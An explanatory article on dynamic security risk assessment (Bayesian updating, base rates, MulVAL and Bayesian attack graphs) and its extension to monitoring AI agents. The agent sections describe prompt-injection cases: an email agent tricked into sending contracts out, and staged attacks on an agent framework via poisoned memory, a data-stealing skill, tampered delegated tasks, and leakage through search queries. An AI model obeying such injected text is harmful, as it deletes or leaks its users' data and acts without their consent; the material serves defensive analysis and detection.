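# Dynamic risk assessment for security, and its use on AI agents at runtime

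## What dynamic risk assessment measures and when it is updated

Dynamic risk assessment recalculates how likely a security failure is, and how much harm it would do, while the system is running. Each recalculation draws on new events, such as a suspicious login, a newly published software flaw, or a program that starts to behave oddly. Researchers have proposed such methods for company networks, industrial control systems, smart cities and connected vehicles. A newer application is to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. An agent with access to a company's email and files can do damage within seconds, so a safety judgement made before launch may soon be out of date.

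### Risk as expected loss

ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything, and it doesn't give a way to calculate risk. Expected loss is the useful definition for calculation. It is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the loss that outcome would cause, added up over all the bad outcomes.

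risk = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + … + pₙ × cₙ

Suppose a server holds a shop's customer records, and over the next thirty days there is a 2% chance that somebody steals them, which would cost $500,000, and a 5% chance of an outage, which would cost $40,000. The risk, measured as expected loss, is 0.02 × $500,000 + 0.05 × $40,000, or $12,000. Then a detector sends an alert that something suspicious may have happened, and the shop's security team raises the probability of theft to 20%. The other figures stay the same, so the risk rises to $102,000.

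Expressing risk in dollars lets us compare it with the cost of a response. Suppose that taking the server offline would cost $15,000 in lost sales and would rule out the theft. Before the alert, that was more than the $10,000 expected loss it would avoid. After the alert, the same $15,000 avoids an expected loss of $100,000, so taking the server offline is worthwhile even though the odds are still four to one against a theft being under way.

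A risk figure means little without its time window. A 2% chance in each month comes to about 21.5% over a year, if the months are independent. Expected loss also does not show the spread of outcomes. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million both give an expected loss of $10,000, but a firm that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. The costs are usually guesses, and often less reliable than the probabilities.

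Many security products avoid these difficulties by reporting a risk score, a number used to rank cases or trigger action that need not be a probability. A score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of an incident, and multiplying it by the cost of an incident does not give an expected loss. Scores are good for deciding which alert to open first, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to shut down a server unless someone has checked how past cases with that score turned out.

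### Periodic and event-driven updating

Traditionally, organisations assess security risk every quarter or every year. A team interviews the people who run each system, agrees on likelihoods and costs, and enters them in a register, often a spreadsheet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in its Special Publication 800-30: prepare for the assessment, carry it out, communicate the result, and keep the assessment up to date. In SP 800-137, a companion document on continuous monitoring, NIST also recommends that organisations check each security control as often as its volatility and importance warrant, and automate the checks on controls that change quickly and that a machine can verify, such as the disabling of inactive accounts.

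Official guidance does not prevent frequent updating. However, in *Automation in Cyber Risk Management*, an April 2026 review of standards, research and tools, Belli, Maunero and Prinetto concluded that daily practice still relies on periodic interviews that are only weakly connected to live data. They attribute this partly to the standards, which call for both monitoring and risk estimates but do not specify how monitoring should feed into the estimates. They write that this link "remains mostly manual". The review did not grade the quality of its sources or count how many firms work this way, so it is better evidence of the gap in the standards than of industry practice.

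Academic models have had a similar problem. One framework for cloud computing takes its impact estimates from the consensus of an expert panel. *Network Risk Estimation* (2025) criticizes this because a panel cannot reconvene whenever the network changes. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) covers 82 studies of how to decide which software flaws to fix first, and reports that many of the approaches rely on static models that do not easily incorporate new threat information.

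An event-driven assessment recalculates when something happens, such as an alert or the publication of a new flaw, rather than on a fixed schedule. On a quarterly schedule, the $12,000 figure for the shop's server could remain in use for three months after the alert that made it wrong. But a model that updates only when events arrive misses what can be learned from their absence. A quiet week after an alert is some evidence that the alert was false, though it may also mean that the detector has stopped working. A sensible event-driven design therefore also uses a slow timer to reduce the weight given to old alerts and check that the sensors still work.

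People often describe these systems as working in "near real time". No fixed number of seconds goes with the phrase. What it requires is a race that the defender wins:

time to get the evidence + time to calculate + time to respond < time until the harm

Suppose an intruder needs 40 minutes to get from a first foothold to the customer records. The detector raises an alert after 5 minutes, the model takes 1 minute to update the risk figure, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to cut the connection. The total is 26 minutes, which is fast enough. At night the engineer needs 50 minutes, so the response comes too late to stop the intruder, even if the model updates in a second. Fast calculation also doesn't make up for old data. A risk figure recalculated every second from last week's scan misses any changes to the network since then.

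The literature explains how to calculate risk in more detail than how to respond to it. *Cases of dynamic risk management in cybersecurity* (Georgousis and Stoitsis, June 2025) reviews 52 papers and describes, among others, an architecture with one layer for collecting data, one for predicting attacks and one for treating the risk. The treatment layer is meant to be the core, but the original work does not describe it in detail. The review illustrates the whole process with a national power grid. Meters and substations supply readings, a statistical model finds an odd pattern of consumption, the system rates it a medium risk, and the operators push out a configuration change to stop an intruder from moving between devices. The example helps show how the steps are meant to fit together, but it gives no timings, so a reader cannot tell whether the response would come before the harm.

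### What goes in, and what the methods do with it

Much of the slow-moving input comes from vulnerability scans. A scanner compares the software on each machine with a public catalogue of known flaws, each with an identifier that begins with "CVE" (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Most of these flaws have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how badly exploitation would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

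CVSS measures severity, not risk. A flaw with a score of 9.8 on an isolated test machine may matter less than a 6.5 on a server that takes payments. Nevertheless, many dynamic models rescale the exploitability part of the score to between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability that an attack succeeds. This is convenient because the scores are public and free, but the rescaled number is still a rating of difficulty, not a frequency. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days, so a defender still has to adapt it to a particular network.

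The fast-changing input comes from intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic or activity on a machine and raise alerts. Larger organisations collect these alerts and records from firewalls, login systems and antivirus software in a central log called a SIEM (security information and event management system). A typical dynamic model takes its starting probabilities from the scans and revises them as alerts come in.

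How dynamic risk assessment revises its risk estimates depends on the class of method. An attack graph is a directed graph of the steps an attacker could take, each enabled by earlier ones. A defender can use it to see that a minor flaw on a web server matters because it lets an attacker reach the database behind the server. The graph needs recalculating when the network changes, for example when somebody adds a machine or installs a patch.

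A Bayesian network is an acyclic graph of uncertain variables, each with a probability table conditional on its parents. Evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others, so an alert on the web server also raises the estimated probability that the database is compromised. Much of the difficulty lies in filling in the tables.

Event-driven models and scores update their risk estimate for a machine or a user at every event. Some are Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model, the state (say, whether an intruder controls the machine) is not directly observable, so the model infers it from noisy observations such as alerts. Simpler systems add points for each suspicious event and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

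Machine-learning anomaly detection trains a model on records of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from that behaviour. It needs no list of known attacks, so it can catch new ones. It will also flag unusual but harmless events, such as a new employee's activity or a software update.

These classes overlap, and the labels in the literature can be misleading. A 2023 systematic review of 50 dynamic models, which Georgousis and Stoitsis build on, put 47% of its studies under "AI and machine learning", more than under any other heading. That category also includes Bayesian networks and attack trees (relatives of attack graphs that branch out from the attacker's goal), and in some of those models experts set the probabilities by hand.

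The evidence that such models work is limited. The 2023 review describes eleven that use Bayesian networks, all of which their designers demonstrated on simulations, worked examples or case studies. Five of them ran on a simulated chemical process. Outside that group, one attack-graph model used scan data from an industrial control system. Simulations can show that a model computes its answer quickly and that the number rises when an attack begins, but not that events given a 20% probability happen one time in five, because the simulated attacks follow probabilities that the designers chose. Georgousis and Stoitsis could not answer the question by pooling results either, because the models and their measures of success differed too much.

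### When the monitored system is an AI agent

Their review considers generative AI as something defenders and attackers use. With AI agents, the model itself has to be monitored, and most of the standard inputs no longer fit. The natural record to use is the trajectory, the ordered list of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one task. A tool call is a request from the model to run an outside function, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or making a payment.

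| In a computer network | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Host (a machine or account) | The agent, with its tools, its memory and the data it can reach |
| Vulnerability | A permission wider than the task needs, or a channel that carries strangers' text to the model |
| Alert from an intrusion detector | A flag on a message, a tool call or a whole trajectory |
| Central log of alerts | The stored trajectories |
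| Patching or isolating the machine | Blocking a call, asking a person to approve it, or withdrawing a permission |

An agent that sorts a manager's email might receive a message with a hidden instruction to collect recent contracts and send them to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. The agent opens the message, searches the files, attaches three contracts and sends them. Each of these calls is routine and within the agent's permissions, but the sequence is harmful. The same harm could occur without an attacker if the agent misread an innocent request.

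Starting probabilities are harder to obtain for an agent than for a network. No public catalogue assigns a severity score to an agent's tendency to obey text it finds in an email, and that tendency may change with the model, the wording of its instructions and the tools available. There is also less time to calculate the risk. An email leaves as soon as the tool call executes, so a risk figure that arrives two seconds later can only help with the clean-up. Holding every call until the calculation finishes would solve this, but it would also delay the harmless ones.

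### Bayes' rule and the base-rate problem

Whatever the monitored system, the central operation is the same: evidence arrives, and a probability has to change. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call the probability before the evidence the prior, and the probability after it the posterior. For a session that may or may not be malicious, the rule reads:

P(malicious | alert) = P(alert | malicious) × P(malicious) ÷ P(alert)

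The vertical bar means "given". The denominator counts all the ways of getting an alert, true and false:

P(alert) = P(alert | malicious) × P(malicious) + P(alert | harmless) × P(harmless)

Suppose 10,000 sessions pass through a system, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it produces 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, is 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or just under 9%.

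People who hear "95% detection, 1% false alarms" tend to guess a far higher precision because they overlook the base rate, the share of sessions that are malicious. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Better detection barely helps, since a detector that caught all 10 malicious sessions would still have a precision of only 9.1%. With detection at 95%, cutting the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions that get flagged) from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%.

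*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument into computer security. Its example is a small installation with a few dozen users, one security officer, and machines that write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions are attempted each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, the share falls to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them by then.

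He concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. He doubted that detectors of the day could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledged that the weak point was his base rates, which were assumptions that someone would have to measure. Different base rates would change how severe the problem is but not the mathematics behind it.

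The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per call or per session, which matters a good deal for AI agents. Suppose a detector examines every tool call, wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and makes its errors independently. In a harmless session of 50 calls, the chance of at least one false flag, and therefore an interruption, is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

A detector's precision also depends on the share of test sessions that are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious sessions and falsely flags 1% of benign ones has a precision of 99% on a benchmark where half the sessions are malicious. On a service where one session in a thousand is malicious, the same detector's precision is 9%. Precision measured on live agents is therefore more informative than precision measured on a balanced benchmark.

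A 9% alert is still useful. It has raised the probability from 0.1% to 8.7%, and whether that justifies action depends on the expected loss. If a malicious session would cost $500,000, the expected loss from the flagged session is about $43,000. Asking the user to confirm the next step takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though most flagged sessions are harmless. Sending an investigator to every flagged session is harder to justify, and analysts who see mostly false alarms learn to disregard them. The base-rate problem matters most when the response is expensive or needs a person's attention.

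Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. Acting on every alert is costly and ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. Bayes' rule shows why waiting can help. In the example, an alert is 95 times as likely in a malicious session as in a harmless one (95% against 1%), so each alert multiplies the odds that the session is malicious by 95. Those odds start at 10 to 9,990. One alert raises the probability to 8.7%, and a second, if it is independent of the first, raises it to 90%.

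The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a nightly backup copies thousands of files and sets off two detectors that both look for bulk copying. The second alert adds almost no information, but a model that multiplies the odds by 95 twice will put the probability of an attack at 90%. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat two faint alerts on different machines as unrelated when they mark successive steps of one intrusion. To tell these cases apart, a defender needs to know which steps on the network lead to which others.

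## Attack graphs: MulVAL for networks, Agent-BOM for AI agents

An attack graph can show whether two alerts come from successive steps of one intrusion. People can draw such a graph by hand for three machines but not for three hundred, and they would have to redraw it after every change to a program or firewall. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) automated the job with a program that reasons from the output of vulnerability scanners.

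### From facts to a graph

MulVAL works from facts and rules. The facts describe one particular network, for example that the web server runs a program with a certain flaw, or that traffic from the internet can reach port 80 on that server. Scanners and firewall settings supply most of them, while administrators enter by hand who has which account and where the valuable data sit. The rules describe attacks in general. One of them, in simplified form, reads:

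the attacker can run code on a machine
IF a program on the machine has a flaw that allows remote takeover
AND that program listens on some port
AND the attacker can send traffic to that port

This rule contains no names of specific flaws, so when somebody publishes a new flaw, the scanner adds a fact and the rule stays the same. That is why 393 lines of rules were enough for Linux networks, even though people report new flaws every week.

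Two examples from the paper combine into a network of three machines. A web server faces the internet. A file server sits behind a firewall that lets the web server through. A workstation holds a confidential project plan and loads its programs from the file server. The scanners find a flaw in the web software, a flaw in the file server's mount service (which lets other machines attach its folders), and a flaw in libpng, an image library on the workstation. From these facts the rules derive the following:

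| What the attacker gains | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Control of the web server | The flaw in the web software AND a connection from the internet |
| A connection to the file server | Control of the web server AND a firewall that lets it through |
| Control of the file server | A connection to it AND the flaw in the mount service |
| Control of the workstation | Control of the file server AND programs that load from it, OR the flaw in libpng |
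| The project plan | Control of the workstation |

An attacker can take over the file server only if two conditions both hold. There are two ways to take over the workstation. An attacker who controls the file server can replace a shared program with a doctored copy and wait for an employee to run it. The other way is to send an employee an image that exploits libpng. The rule for this second attack includes the assumption that somebody will open the image.

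MulVAL applies its rules until they yield nothing new, then compares the results with a policy that lists who may read or change what. An outsider who has the project plan, for example, violates the policy. Each time MulVAL applies a rule, it records the facts it used and the fact it derived, and these records make up the attack graph. The 2005 program printed a separate tree for each violation. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) showed how to turn the records into one graph.

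The graph shows which repairs matter. Patching libpng alone leaves the route through the two servers open, but patching the mount service as well protects the plan, even though the web server keeps its flaw. Ou and colleagues found a similar case on a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only the one in libpng led to a violation. Only someone who already had access could exploit the other three, which were in the operating system's kernel, and the people with access were trusted. So the administrators could patch only libpng and avoid rebooting machines that had been running for months.

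### What the calculation costs

Some earlier tools tracked every possible state of the whole network, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of privileges an attacker could hold. With 30 privileges, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. MulVAL avoids this by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, which is known as monotonicity. The order of the steps then doesn't matter, and the program needs to derive each privilege only once. The assumption can fail, for instance when an exploit crashes the server it was meant to take over, but it causes little error for most questions about who can reach what.

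Ou and colleagues timed the reasoning on an ordinary desktop computer of the period:

| Machines in the network | Reasoning time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 |
| 2,000 | 15.8 |

Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 machines took about four times as long, so the growth is roughly quadratic. If that pattern held, 10,000 machines would take between six and seven minutes on the same computer. The larger networks were synthetic, with many similar copies of three kinds of machine, and a real company's network is less regular. The 2006 method also generates its graph in quadratic time.

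Gathering the facts took longer than reasoning about them. Scanning a single machine took 236 seconds. Machines can scan themselves in parallel, but in a trial on 33 machines around the world, the first answer arrived after 71 seconds, 25 machines had answered within ten minutes, and four had still not answered after fifteen. The paper recommends that each machine report periodically or when its configuration changes, and that the reasoning run again whenever new data arrive. The graph is then as current as each machine's latest report, so if a laptop last reported on Friday, Monday's graph still shows the software it had on Friday.

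### Matching alerts to steps

MulVAL searches for paths before an attack begins and was designed to complement intrusion detectors. Combining the two makes the graph dynamic. An alert usually identifies a machine and often a flaw or a type of attack, so a program can look up the matching step in the graph. It then adds a new fact, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and searches for paths from there to the target. This needs no new scans as long as the network hasn't changed.

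Suppose the administrators of the three-machine network have patched libpng. An outsider must now compromise the web server, then the file server, then the workstation. A detector reports an exploit against the web software, and the program matches it to the first step, so two machines remain. Cutting the connection between the web server and the file server would close every remaining path, but the website would lose whatever it needs from the file server. If the team hesitates and a second alert shows that the file server has been compromised, cutting that connection no longer protects the plan, because the attacker may already have modified the shared programs. The useful response is then to stop the workstation from loading them.

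Sometimes the alerts don't match the attack paths in the graph. An alert on the file server without an earlier one on the web server could mean that the detector missed the first step, that the alert is false, or that the attacker used a route missing from the graph. The team can use the graph to decide where to look, but not to determine which explanation is right.

Adding a new fact after each alert treats the alert as certain, because a MulVAL fact is either present or absent. The single alert in the base-rate example above had a 9% chance of being real. If every alert moves the attacker forward, false alarms will eventually place a nonexistent attacker at the project plan, and under monotonicity the attacker never moves back. Waiting for alerts on two successive steps would filter out many false alarms, but it would also let a real attacker take the first machine before the graph showed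 any progress. Bayesian attack graphs avoid this choice by giving each step a probability.

### A test against real attackers

MulVAL's logic is sound if its facts are right and its rules are complete. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) checked this in practice by comparing MulVAL's output with what human attackers achieved. They monitored 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organisations, with scripts that imitated office workers. Two teams, one of security researchers and the other of specialists from the Swedish armed forces, attacked for 48 hours with publicly available tools. MulVAL's input was the network settings and the results of a commercial scanner.

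| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, and only 8% of those it had classed as possible. Its predictions were right for 91 of 199 machines (46%). Declaring every machine safe would have been right for 80% of them, but would have missed every compromised machine.

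On all 34 missed machines, the scanner had overlooked the flaw that the attackers used. A single old Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the compromised machines. When the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34, because it treated a remote exploit as giving the attacker an ordinary user's privileges, while these exploits gave full control. After they corrected that as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. Counting any level of access as a compromise also captured all 40, but it marked the vast majority of the untouched machines as vulnerable too.

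The 74 machines that MulVAL flagged but the teams did not take are harder to interpret. Two teams can't try everything in two days, so a machine they failed to take may still be vulnerable. But if "possible" includes attacks that would succeed one time in a thousand, the label is little help in deciding what to patch. MulVAL identifies what an attacker could reach but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and it didn't rank the 495,360 attack paths it found in these eight networks.

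The networks were unusually vulnerable, some machines had not been updated for a decade, and the scripted office workers clicked on every link. The exact percentages should therefore not be applied to a well-run company, and Sommestad and Sandström also advise caution. I think the test is mainly evidence against the claim that one can connect a scanner to an attack graph and trust the result unchecked.

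Even a perfect scanner can't detect flaws that nobody has discovered yet. MulVAL partly addresses this by assuming that a program has an unknown flaw and checking whether the security policy still holds. On a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing each hypothetical flaw alone took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. These tests can show that a network would withstand any one unknown flaw, but not how probable such a flaw is.

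### Agent-BOM: a graph of what an agent did

The same action by an AI agent can be innocent or harmful depending on what led to it. An agent may delete a folder because its user asked it to, or because it read an instruction to do so on a web page. A log of tool calls looks the same in both cases. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a graph that shows the difference. The graph is called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the components of a piece of software.

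Formally, the graph consists of a set of agents, a set of nodes, a set of directed edges, and a function that attaches security attributes to them. The nodes fall into two layers. The static layer holds what exists before a task begins: the agent, its code, language model, prompts, tools, skills (packaged functions that developers add) and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what happens during the task: outside content that comes in, the goal, the context, the reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. The attributes record such matters as whether a source is trusted and whether the user confirmed an action. The edges come in four families:

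| Edges | What they connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | An agent and its parts | The agent has an email tool |
| Runtime evolution | Successive states of a task | A retrieved page influences a decision |
| Cross-layer binding | An event and a tool or memory | An action writes to long-term memory |
| Cross-agent propagation | Two agents | One agent delegates a task to another |

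Agent-BOM's graph resembles MulVAL's, but most of its runtime edges mean that something did happen or that one thing influenced another, whereas an edge in MulVAL's graph means that an attacker could take a step.

An auditor searches the record with path queries. Each query specifies where to start, how to trace back to the source and forward to the consequences, and which conditions make the whole path a violation. Li and colleagues wrote ten, one for each agent risk on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The query for tool misuse starts at a tool and reports a violation if the call had dangerous parameters, untrusted content influenced those parameters, and the call had effects beyond the original task.

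The researchers tried the queries on OpenClaw, an agent framework with access to files, memory and email, running on the model GPT-5. They staged four attacks:

- An attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent stores it in long-term memory and carries it out in a later session.
- A skill that claims to report the weather reads sensitive local files and sends them to an outside address.
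- An attacker alters the task that a planning agent sends to one of two helpers, and the altered task spreads to the next agent.
- A malicious agent tells another to send emails without asking the user. The second agent remembers this as a preference and later acts on it.

In the first attack, the audit starts from the deletion command, traces it back through the stored memory to the outside message, and confirms from the tool's output that the workspace was deleted. Li and colleagues report that their queries reconstructed the chain in all four attacks, which together covered the ten OWASP risks.

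I think this is good evidence that the graph can represent such attacks, but very little evidence of how well it would find them. The researchers chose the attacks and the queries, and report no detection rate, false-alarm rate, running times or results on harmless sessions. Some of the conditions are much vaguer than anything in MulVAL. The query for a hijacked goal tests for "semantic deviation" from the original request, and reasonable auditors might disagree about whether searching a second folder deviates from "find the contract".

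Agent-BOM collects evidence during the task but analyzes it afterwards. The Agent-BOM paper describes it as a tool for auditing and root-cause analysis that doesn't replace sandboxes or access controls. Running its queries faster would not be enough to prevent harm, because several of them require the harm to have occurred. The query for tool misuse, for example, needs an effect on the outside world, so it can detect a folder's deletion only after the folder is gone. A live version would have to analyze the path up to, but not including, the action, with less evidence and probably more false alarms.

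An audit after the fact could still be in time in one case. The poisoned memory was stored between two sessions, so a check at the end of the first might have found it before the second began. Whether such a check is practical depends on how quickly the graph can be updated with new events across sessions and agents, and Li and colleagues leave incremental updates to future work.

### Scoring attack-defence trees with CVSS

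Neither graph ranks its paths. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) attempts to rank attack paths for a hospital assistant built on a language model. It uses attack-defence trees, which start from an attacker's goal, branch into the ways of reaching it, and attach defences to the steps they hinder. The trees describe a design before anyone deploys it, so there is no scan to draw on. The attacker's three goals are to interfere with medical procedures, to leak health records and to block access to those records.

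Each step gets the exploitability part of a CVSS score, which combines how remotely the attacker can act, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether it needs a victim's help. The maximum is 3.89. No catalogue scores most attacks on language models, so Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published software flaw that resembles each step and use its exploitability score. The tree takes the highest value where the attacker has alternatives, because the attacker will choose the easiest, and the lowest where several steps are all necessary.

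For prompt injection, the attacker must first gain a way to feed text to the model and then deliver the malicious instruction. The five ways to feed it text have values of 2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07 and 2.22, so the first stage gets the highest, 3.89. The second stage and the whole path also get 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the impact on medical procedures and rounding up gives a final score of 7.5 out of 10.

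By my count of the published results, 13 of the 15 attack branches score 7.5, so the scores do little to distinguish them. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this but reply that the structure of the trees and the change in score when a defence is added matter more than the score itself. That is partly fair. In their example, securing all five entry points lowers the prompt-injection score to 5.3, while filtering and separating the model's inputs lowers it only to 5.9.

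But the changes have their own problems. Once all five ways in are secure, requiring a person to approve high-impact actions leaves the score at 5.3, because it doesn't change the lowest value on the path. Yet if that person stopped nine out of ten harmful actions, the risk would fall by 90%. Taking the lowest value also ignores the length of a path. Three independent steps that each succeed half the time will all succeed only one time in eight, but the rule would rate that path the same as a single step.

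The scores are not dynamic either. By design, alerts and logs don't change the scores, since they don't make a single attack harder to carry out. Even marking a step in the tree as complete may not change the score. In the undefended hospital assistant, an attacker who already had a way to feed text to the model would still face a second stage worth 3.89, and the score would still be 7.5. Because the score can stay the same when an attacker is halfway to the goal, it may be useful for planning defences but not for deciding whether to interrupt a session.

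### When no rule lists the use of a tool

MulVAL needs few rules because most network attacks give the attacker one of the same few abilities, such as running code or writing to a file. An agent's tools are harder to summarise. Suppose an agent can read a folder of contracts and search the web, and its owners have removed its email tool to prevent leaks. The agent could still leak part of a contract by putting it in a search query, but a graph whose only rule about leaks concerns email would not show that path.

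One answer is to write broader rules, such as one that assumes any tool that contacts the outside world could send out anything the agent has read. This rule covers the search query even if nobody thought of it, but it also covers many leaks that will never happen. An agent with six sources of confidential data and five tools that reach the internet would have thirty possible leaks, most of them false alarms. MulVAL had a similar problem in the test with human attackers. When any level of access counted as a compromise, its predictions covered all the successful attacks but also most of the machines that the attackers didn't compromise. Broad rules are still good for setting permissions, such as blocking web searches in any session that has opened a contract, but they would produce too many false alerts for someone to review.

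Recording what the agent does avoids some of this. In Agent-BOM, an unforeseen search query would appear in the graph with its parameters. Recognising it as a leak takes a graph query that compares the search text with the contracts. Li and colleagues expect analysts to write new graph queries as people disclose new risks, which helps only after the first incident. The record can also be incomplete. If the agent writes and runs a script, a hundred file operations may appear as one action unless something also monitors the script.

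## Bayesian attack graphs: the model of Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray

MulVAL can show that an attacker could get from the internet to a database, but not how likely this is. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012) gave every step in the graph a probability, so that evidence of an attack on one machine changes the probabilities for the others. Earlier researchers had also combined attack graphs with Bayesian networks but, according to Poolsappasit and colleagues, did not specify how to obtain the probability of each step or how a defender with a limited budget should respond.

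### Nodes, tables and the CVSS rule

Each node stands for a true-or-false statement about the network, such as "the attacker has user access to the mail server". Each edge is an attack step, labelled with the probability that the step works for an attacker who has reached its starting node. The few nodes with no incoming edges represent possible attackers, and the administrator gives each one a prior probability by judgement.

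Every other node has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents. An AND node requires all of its parents, while an OR node requires only one. If two parents are true and their steps work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the node's probability is:

AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If two steps have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an AND node, which needs both, gets a probability of 0.3, and an OR node, which needs at least one, gets 0.8. In MulVAL, an attacker who meets the conditions for a step always succeeds, but in this model the exploit can still fail.

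The step probabilities come from version 2 of CVSS. Its exploitability part has three components: how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, and how often the attacker has to log in. Each component has a published value for each level. The model multiplies the three values and doubles the result, which puts the easiest exploits at almost exactly 1:

| Where the attacker must be | Complexity | Login needed | Calculation | Probability |
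|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the network | Low | None | 2 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704 | 1.00 |
| Anywhere on the network | Medium | None | 2 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.704 | 0.86 |
| Anywhere on the network | High | None | 2 × 1.0 × 0.35 × 0.704 | 0.49 |
| On the machine itself | Low | None | 2 × 0.395 × 0.71 × 0.704 | 0.39 |

The paper demonstrates the calculation on a file-transfer server. A remote attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker exploits a flaw in the file-transfer program with probability 0.85 and one in the remote-login program with probability 0.70. Exploiting the first flaw then gives full control of the server with probability 0.65, and exploiting the second always does. Before any incident, the probability that the attacker has exploited the login flaw is 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the probability of full control is about 0.61. If the administrator then discovers that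 an attacker has full control, the probability for the login flaw rises to 0.81. Evidence of an attack updates the probabilities of its possible causes as well as those of whatever the attacker could reach next.

### A chain worked by hand

The effect of an alert is easier to see in a chain with a single route. Suppose an attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker compromises the web server with probability 0.6, and from there compromises the database with probability 0.5. Before any alert, the probability of compromise is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the web server and 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 for the database.

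A detector on the web server raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the attacker has taken the server and 0.05 if not. The chance of an alert is therefore 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.365, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability for the server:

P(server taken | alert) = 0.336 ÷ 0.365 ≈ 0.92

The alert is evidence about the database only because it is evidence about the server, so the database's probability becomes 0.92 × 0.5, or about 0.46. It is also possible that an active attacker failed to take the server and the alert was a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.014. The probability of an active attacker is therefore (0.336 + 0.014) ÷ 0.365, or about 0.96.

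| | Before | Alert, allowing for error | Alert treated as certain | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker active | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Web server taken | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Database taken | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Poolsappasit and colleagues treat alerts as certain. They define an attack incident as evidence that a node is true, so the node's probability becomes 1. They suggest replacing the zeros in the tables with small numbers, to allow for attacks that nobody has discovered yet. This weakens what an incident implies about earlier steps, but it doesn't allow for false alerts.

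In the chain, allowing for the detector's errors lowers the database's probability only from 0.50 to 0.46, because a prior of 0.7 makes an attack likely before the detector reports anything. With a prior of 0.01, the same alert raises the web server's probability from 0.006 to about 0.09 and the database's to about 0.04. Treating the alert as certain would still give 1 and 0.5. If losing the database would cost $500,000, the expected loss is about $22,000 with the detector's errors included and $250,000 without them. This is the base-rate problem again, and a Bayesian network accounts for it only if it models those errors.

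In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) criticize the prior of 0.7, which is also the example value in Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray's paper. They point out that with a prior below 1, evidence of a break-in on one machine raises the probability of every other node, including those on routes where nobody has seen anything. They consider this misleading and set the prior to 1, because the starting node only means that attackers control their own computers. In the chain, a prior of 1 would give 0.60 for the web server and 0.30 for the database before any alert.

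A prior of 1 gives the chance that an attacker who is trying would succeed, which is useful for comparing routes. Calculating an expected loss instead requires the chance that somebody has actually taken the database, which depends on whether anybody is trying. An alert is a reason to believe that somebody is, so it is reasonable for the probabilities to rise across the whole network. The weakness of the 0.7 prior is that Poolsappasit and colleagues don't give it a time window.

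### The test network and its countermeasures

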